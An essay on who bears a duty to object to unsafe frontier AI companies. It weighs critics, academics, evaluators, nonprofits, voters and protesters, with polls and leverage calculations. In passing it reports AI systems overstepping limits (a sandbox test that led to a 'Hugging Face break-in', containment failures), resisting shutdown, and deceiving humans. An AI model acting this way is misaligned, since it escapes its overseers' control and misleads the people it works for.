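Outsiders can criticise a company's leaders by name much more easily than employees whose pay those leaders approve. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nate Soares of MIRI accused Dario Amodei of changing the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans. Soares didn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one expects to do it more safely than competitors, but argued that anyone who chooses to must also do everything in their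 power to change the circumstances.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has nearly the opposite complaint. She thinks Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm today's chatbots do, for example through ordinary errors. A legislator who listens to both critics still has to decide which danger to address first.

Outsiders can also testify to governments without having to defend an employer. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio rejected the companies' main excuse for racing: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Bengio, who has urged safety staff to leave the companies, could say this without contradicting himself, whereas an executive would have to explain why their own company hadn't slowed down.

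Testing models is harder. Anyone can buy access to a released model and look for faults, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks a ban or even a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish good-faith testing, which outside testers of computer security often get. The professor therefore faces some personal risk, and it is highest for dissent that produces new evidence.

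### Helping staff who lose their jobs

Outsiders can also reduce the risk for employees who object. Charitable foundations funded the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, and Joe Benton already had a job lined up at METR when he explained why he left Anthropic. The head of an endowed institute could go further and promise in advance to consider hiring anyone who loses a job for raising a safety concern. Such an offer would remove much of the loss for the engineer in the invented example.

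Universities are especially useful to foreign staff because American universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas, so they can sponsor a recruit at any time of year. The recruit would earn far less than at a frontier company but could stay in the country.

A respected scientist can also tell a court or a journalist that a dismissed employee's worry was reasonable. Such testimony could decide a case under the proposed federal whistleblower law, which protects only reasonable beliefs. Former colleagues may be too frightened to say so, and the company can't threaten a professor's career as it can theirs. But the professor usually hasn't seen the confidential evidence, as with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. A supporter can still pay for a lawyer or offer the employee work without vouching for their account.

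### Two collective statements

In a letter on 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to standardise how companies contain AI models and to record containment failures. Companies would report all such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, as saying that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security.

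The demand suits people who lack inside information, because meeting it would give them some and so increase their leverage. The idea was not entirely new, since Canada's AI minister had proposed an international board with similar powers two weeks before the letter, but the support of 400 scientists makes such a proposal easier to defend.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a much sharper statement in November and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three charges that CAIS made alongside it:

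- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its safety policy.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

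The statement's website names about 90 of its signers. Roughly half are professors, and only two of those are assistant professors, who usually don't have tenure yet. One would expect this if personal risk affects who objects, though the organisers probably chose to display their most eminent supporters. Several other signers run their own AI companies, so not all the signers are disinterested.

The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and, they say, uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. A reputation for safety helps attract cautious staff and customers, so disputing it gives outsiders some leverage they wouldn't have over a company that had never claimed to be careful. But other companies may learn from this to promise less about safety.

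Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson said in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its safety policy, which sets out when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That doesn't rebut the second charge, because a company can have a policy on when to slow down without committing to stop if its rivals continue.

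The statement had one day to affect the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. It may affect recruitment more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

### How far academics depend on the companies

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for funding sources. The share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over the last five years studied, companies funded 10% of the papers, public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%, and the rest acknowledged no funding.

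By this measure, most academics could refuse company money and keep their laboratories open. But the figures are a lower bound. They leave out funding that authors didn't mention, and the database didn't include NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The data also stop in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared and investment in AI rose sharply.

Gnewuch and Ruas cite a less reassuring earlier finding, that 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This can exaggerate dependence, because one such author is enough for a paper to count. If every paper had five authors whose ties were independent of one another, only about 16% of authors would need ties to produce that figure. Neither the 10% nor the 59% shows whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

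Tenured professors also have students who want jobs. Another study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that 25% of AI researchers at five leading research institutions had moved to industry. A professor might reasonably fear that attacking a company would hurt a student's chances there, and staying quiet for the student's sake can feel considerate rather than cowardly. The fear may be exaggerated, and it is unclear how often companies hold a professor's views against a student.

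The companies also have far more computing power than any university. A laboratory that studies the most capable models needs a company's permission to look inside them, and often needs the company's computers as well. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies pick the best groups, but an ambitious young researcher could conclude that company money helps a career.

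If criticising a company would end the access that the professor's research depends on, the professor in the example might lose 15 points instead of 2. The ratio would then fall from 50 to below 7, and a multiplier of 8 would excuse the professor. So academics who need nothing from the companies have the strongest duty to object, but they often know the least about the models. About half the professors named on the November statement are mathematicians, philosophers or lawyers.

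Refusing company money is one way for an AI researcher to limit what they would lose by objecting. Like the professors who pledged to refuse SDI grants, a researcher who does this probably won't stop the research, because another laboratory will take the money. But they can criticise the company later without having to dismiss staff who depend on its funding, and readers will know that. A researcher who can't do without the money could at least ask for several years of it in advance, with no company veto over publication.

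### Nonprofits and Anthropic's shareholders

Staff at safety nonprofits don't have tenure, and many of the nonprofits' likely donors will soon be Anthropic shareholders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that this wealth could flood nonprofits connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long ranked AI among the greatest risks. Opinions differed on whether that would be good.

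*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, or about $112 billion. The company also matches employees' charitable gifts, and *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes the cost to shareholders. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so a lot of nonprofits are waiting and hoping for donations.

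Suppose an employee has promised a safety nonprofit 20,000 shares worth $80 each. If the nonprofit campaigns for a law that halves the share price, it loses $800,000 even if the donor doesn't mind the campaign. Donors who do mind can give to groups they find more sensible. Those groups will then grow faster than the critics, even if no donor asks anyone to keep quiet.

Some employees may instead fund groups that want to restrain Anthropic, since many joined the company because AI frightened them. The November statement is also evidence against the most pessimistic view, because leaders of at least ten AI nonprofits signed it as the windfall approached. But nonprofits counting on Anthropic's money would have been the least likely to sign, so the list of signatories can't show that those who didn't sign feel free to criticise.

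### Evaluators who need permission

Even outside evaluators who take no money from AI companies depend on them for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that developers mostly decide how much access to give, and that evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's training data or inner workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) adds that evaluators typically get too little time and technical information. Since then, OpenAI has given METR and Redwood its transcripts of the Hugging Face incident, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with privileges similar to employees'.

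Kalkar and colleagues write that the companies still largely control what evaluators test, who pays them and what the public learns, and that disputes over publication have already begun. They work for organisations that carry out or promote evaluations and could gain from the reforms they propose, but the January papers describe much the same dependence on the companies.

An evaluator who loses a company's trust may also lose the access it needs to assess that company's models well. That could be one reason nobody on the November statement's public list gives METR, Redwood or Apollo Research as an affiliation. Evaluators also have a respectable reason not to sign, since calling a company unsafe makes it harder to persuade anyone that their next test of its model is fair. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors and the head of an evaluation company, did sign.

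Evaluators would be freer if the companies they test neither chose nor paid them. Kalkar and colleagues discuss paying them from a separate fund. State laws go only part of the way. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California's new scheme will certify evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one.

### "They have nothing to lose"

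A company can reply, with some justification, that a signature from someone who risks nothing proves very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of professors who think a company is dangerous would sign a statement against it, and that 20% of those who don't would also sign, perhaps to please their friends. A signature then triples the odds that the signer believes the company is dangerous. Suppose also that 5% of worried researchers at the company would resign and give up a fortune, but only 0.1% of unworried ones would. A resignation then multiplies the odds by 50. Four signatures would be stronger evidence than one resignation if the professors had decided independently, because together they would multiply the odds by 81. But people who sign the same statement have often read the same articles, so each additional signature probably adds less evidence than the first.

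When a professor in this example doesn't sign, the odds that they think the company is dangerous fall by half, but when a researcher doesn't resign, the odds barely change because almost everyone stays whatever they believe. An official who notices that the people with nothing to lose are quiet can reasonably conclude that they aren't worried. This is a strong reason to expect the people who risk least to object first. If tenured professors who fear a disaster say nothing, they mislead the public in a way that a frightened engineer doesn't, and they leave that engineer to object first.

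The company's reply also works only against objections that people have to take on trust. If a professor publishes a test that makes a model misbehave and others can repeat it, nobody needs to know what the professor risked. Outsiders can also back their objections with money, by giving up consulting fees or spending part of a grant on a dismissed engineer's salary. Professors have a particular reason to do this if they urge company staff to resign, because they are asking others to take a risk they don't face themselves.

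## Citizens of the countries that host the companies

An American voter who objects to a frontier AI company risks even less than a tenured professor who does, but a single vote gives them almost no power over the company. Voters might still share the duty to object because of what they can do together and how their country is connected to the danger.

A frontier company can run tests in a leaky sandbox because its host country's law allows it. The host government could forbid such tests more directly than any foreign government could. Citizens may also benefit from the taxes the companies pay and from company shares in their own pension funds, but this is a fairly weak reason for them in particular to object, since people all over the world use the models.

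### Acting through the state

The political theorist Avia Pasternak (2021) argues in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* that citizens of a democracy act together when they pay taxes, obey the law and vote. Because these acts enable the state to make and carry out policies, she argues, citizens share responsibility for righting its wrongs, including those they opposed.

In *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Schwenkenbecher gives the example of Spain, where polls in 2003 found that more than 90% of people opposed their government's decision to join the Iraq war. On Pasternak's view, even those who marched against the war could owe a share of the compensation for it, though they weren't to blame.

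Pasternak writes about wrongs that states commit. A frontier company isn't the state, so her theory applies to unsafe AI only if the government wrongs people by failing to protect them from the company. That is plausible if the danger is as serious as many of the companies' own staff believe.

Beerbohm's *In Our Name* (2012) bases the duty on what citizens cause. People who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are "coprincipals" in it. More often, citizens are "accessories" because they elect someone who then acts unjustly. Voting for the losing candidate doesn't fully clear a person, because they still support and benefit from the same institutions. Not voting doesn't fully clear them either.

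Beerbohm thinks citizens should therefore reduce their "complicity footprint", mostly by thinking. They must work out some rough principles of justice and test them against opposing arguments, which they can do by reading alone. Joining in public deliberation goes beyond their duty, but they must protest when they see an injustice being done.

A reviewer of *In Our Name* worries that this encourages a narcissistic concern with one's own innocence. The worry is reasonable, because a voter can reduce their complicity without making anyone safer. A theory based on leverage avoids this problem because the duty to object then depends on what the objection is likely to change.

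### Citizens who neither chose nor understand the policy

Most people never chose their citizenship, and hardly any chose their country's AI policy. Pasternak replies that people don't choose their families either, yet families create obligations, and that most citizens of democracies consider citizenship part of who they are. She exempts people who see the state as forced on them. Schwenkenbecher objects that this exemption would also cover people whose alienation comes from conspiracy theories, and suggests exempting only people who have taken due care over their beliefs.

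Ignorance is harder to dismiss as a reason for not objecting. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of American adults, found that just under half could correctly judge whether AI can already deceive humans. Even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

Pasternak excuses citizens when the state hides "deep" secrets, meaning activities they wouldn't recognise as part of their shared project. Voters knew nothing about the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they could know that the United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. A voter doesn't need to understand sandboxes to ask whether anyone independent inspects them, just as a bus passenger doesn't need to understand brakes to want them inspected.

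### One vote and many votes

The voter in the earlier example had a leverage of 0.001%, which was close to a guess. For elections there is a rough formula. If *n* people vote, and *f* is the height of the forecast's probability curve at exactly half the vote, one extra vote changes the winner with a probability of about

f / 2n

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and forecasters expect a tie with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Then *f* is about 10, and an extra vote has a 1 in 60,000 chance of deciding the election. Suppose also that electing the more safety-minded candidate makes an AI safety law 1 percentage point more likely to pass. One vote then has a 1 in 6 million chance of securing the law.

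Even that small chance matters, because the law would affect the whole country. If it spared each of 340 million residents a loss of just 0.01 points, a hundredth of a month's pay, the total would be 3.4 million points. The vote's expected good would be about 0.57 points, 28 times the 0.02 points the voter gives up by spending an afternoon reading.

The table adds three more people, also with invented numbers. The first is a voter in a district where forecasters expect a 60–40 result. The second is an organiser whose three months of work bring 3,000 extra voters to the polls in the close district. The third is a legislator who makes the law 5 percentage points more likely to pass by sponsoring it, but may lose their seat.

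| Person | Chance of securing the law | Expected good (G) | Personal cost (C) | G ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter, close district | 1 in 6 million | 0.57 | 0.02 | 28 |
| Voter, safe district | 1 in 137 million | 0.025 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Organiser | 1 in 2,000 | 1,700 | 3 | 570 |
| Legislator | 1 in 20 | 170,000 | 50 | 3,400 |

If people may count their own losses 8 times as heavily as other people's, only the voter in the safe district is excused. That voter may still have more influence in a primary election, where fewer people vote. Beerbohm adds that votes affect the margin as well as the result, and that a president who wins narrowly can't claim much of a mandate.

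The organiser has 3,000 times the leverage of one voter in the same district, assuming nobody organises 3,000 people on the other side. Few people can organise that many voters alone, but many can join a group that already does, as Young's parameter of collective ability suggests. The legislator has the strongest duty, and it comes with the office. A speech expressing concern doesn't fulfil that duty, because a legislator can also hold hearings, demand documents and write bills.

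All this assumes that the law would help. Votes for a badly designed law could do harm on the same scale, so voters first need to do some of the thinking Beerbohm describes.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful because it surveyed mostly the same people in the spring and again in the summer. The table paraphrases the questions.

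| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
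| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The same | Would you oppose or support new data centres in your area? | 61% oppose, 14% support |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |

The last poll needs the most careful reading. Its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, was campaigning against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations, that critics warned of "extreme risks" and that supporters expected "enormous benefits". Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third supported both. Those respondents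 were probably expressing general caution rather than choosing a policy.

More recent polls have had similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

These opinions are hard to turn into votes. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who think AI is moving too fast may also worry about different dangers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) cites a Minnesota truck driver who said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

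### The votes on data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures in favour of them. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding, but most of the rest can stop or delay construction.

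Local votes against data centers are the clearest example of citizens using joint leverage over the AI industry. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters opposed the developments.

Most of them don't seem to have been objecting to unsafe AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists their concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and economic effects. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when canvassers knocked.

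The two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center support this reading. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the shares of people who wanted more regulation or expected AI to harm the country barely changed. People who never used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect harm (54% against 29%), but the two groups opposed local data centres at nearly the same rate (64% and 60%). If fear of AI were driving the opposition, the gap between those last two figures would probably be bigger.

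Objections to electricity bills and water use are legitimate, but a company can meet them without making its models safer. It could pay for its own power plant, recycle its cooling water or build in another town. One of the approved measures, in Perry, Ohio, only requires developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Enough bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but they wouldn't get anyone to monitor a training run.

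AI safety campaigners may gain allies by joining the fight over data centres, but legislators may offer cheaper electricity and consider the matter settled. Safety campaigners in such a coalition should keep a separate demand that cheaper electricity can't satisfy, such as independent inspection.

Voters who pass a law directly also take on more responsibility for it. If it turns out to be unjust, they become what Beerbohm calls coprincipals. Mahoney notes that data centres are more likely to be in communities of color, so a ban in a town with good lawyers could push the next data centre into a town without them.

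### A petition, a walkout and a hunger strike

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a petition calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the petition didn't explain how a ban would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that agreeing on a goal motivates people to work out the details. A year later the United States still had no such ban.

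Protesters held a walkout on 20 October 2026 to call for a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner groups, including Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. Activists rallied across 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. One sign there read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", so even a protest outside a frontier company's office mixed the two objections.

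On 23 November, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wants Anthropic to stop working on self-improving AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, among other demands. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender set eight conditions and would end the strike if any one were met. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December.

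Callender is risking a great deal for very little leverage, so nobody could have a duty to do the same. A hunger strike, like a resignation, is strong evidence that the person believes in the danger, but someone without inside knowledge can't add much evidence that the danger is real.

Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how reluctant they are to take drastic measures. They may be reluctant because they doubt that such measures work, rather than because they don't believe their own warnings, as a sceptic could conclude. The activist Guido Reichstadter went without food outside Anthropic's offices for about a month in 2025, and the company kept developing AI.

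### The legislators' appeal

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said an agreement wouldn't replace legislation, but that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

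In July more than a thousand AI staff had asked the government for help because companies couldn't slow down alone. The legislators were now asking the companies to go first because the government was too slow. Each group had a fair point, but if each waits for the other, nobody slows down. State legislators can't negotiate treaties or change federal competition law, which an agreement between competitors to slow down might break. But they can pass stricter state laws, and they have a stronger duty to do that than to write appeals.

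Company leaders were calling for a slowdown by mid-September. The appeal may have contributed, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn far more attention.

Officials can gain from this kind of dissent, since most voters share their concern. The Center for AI Safety noted that two of the five, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, had announced runs for Congress in 2025. Officials also take a risk, because a political committee funded by AI investors and executives said it would spend heavily to defeat Bores.

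### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is probably the closest precedent for a mass movement against a dangerous technology. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify that the other had stopped. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn ten states voted on a freeze, and nine approved it.

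The freeze votes had no legal force over foreign policy, but they made voters' views on it clear. Many of the data centre measures are binding, but they have little to do with safety, and support for them could be read as a complaint about electricity bills. Supporters of AI safety could copy the freeze campaign by putting one simple question about dangerous AI on many ballots at once.

The campaign also shows the limits of popular support. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea and President Reagan opposed it. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Polls had found large majorities in favour of a freeze, but most voters evidently cared more about other issues, and the same could easily happen with AI.

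The superpowers never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to that agreement. Changes in the Soviet leadership surely mattered too.

### Citizens of China

China also hosts companies that train very capable models, but its citizens can't vote out the government that regulates those companies. They can be imprisoned for organising a protest, and that loss would exceed any sensible cap on what morality can require.

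Pasternak's theory gives a second reason to excuse them. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), she argues that most citizens of non-democratic states aren't full participants in the state and shouldn't be held liable for its wrongs. People who have never been free to reflect on their citizenship can't be said to have accepted it. Many Chinese citizens do feel attached to their state, and it's hard to tell how far propaganda explains this.

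Protest in China can still have leverage. In November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against harsh COVID restrictions. Police detained some of the protesters, a few of them for months, but the government dropped most of the restrictions in December. The economic damage and the spread of the virus may explain the reversal better than the protests do. Ordinary people can't have a duty to risk detention for such an uncertain result.

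A few people in China can object at much lower risk than most. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most eminent computer scientists, has signed joint statements with Western colleagues about the dangers of advanced AI. Scientists who advise the government privately may have more leverage than any public protest, so they have a stronger duty to object.

The silence of Chinese citizens doesn't excuse American voters from objecting. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same argument about the Soviet Union and responded by demanding a mutual, verifiable halt. Unlike most Chinese citizens, Americans can safely press for a similar halt to AI development.

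### People with no vote

Most of the world's people live in countries without a frontier AI company. If an AI system causes a global disaster, they will suffer too, but they can't vote for the legislators who could prevent it.

Some citizens of other countries have leverage by other routes. Citizens of the European Union elect governments that regulate any model sold there. Dutch voters have some influence over ASML, the company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A farmer in Malawi has no comparable leverage and can do little except hope that their government speaks up at the United Nations. The farmer has as strong an interest in objecting as anyone, but a duty to object would be almost impossible for them to fulfil.

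Their exclusion strengthens host-country voters' duty. The calculation for the American voter counted only 340 million residents. If the law would spare all eight billion people the same small loss, every expected good in the table becomes about 24 times larger. The ratio for the voter in the safe district rises from 1.2 to about 29, so a multiplier of 8 no longer excuses not voting.
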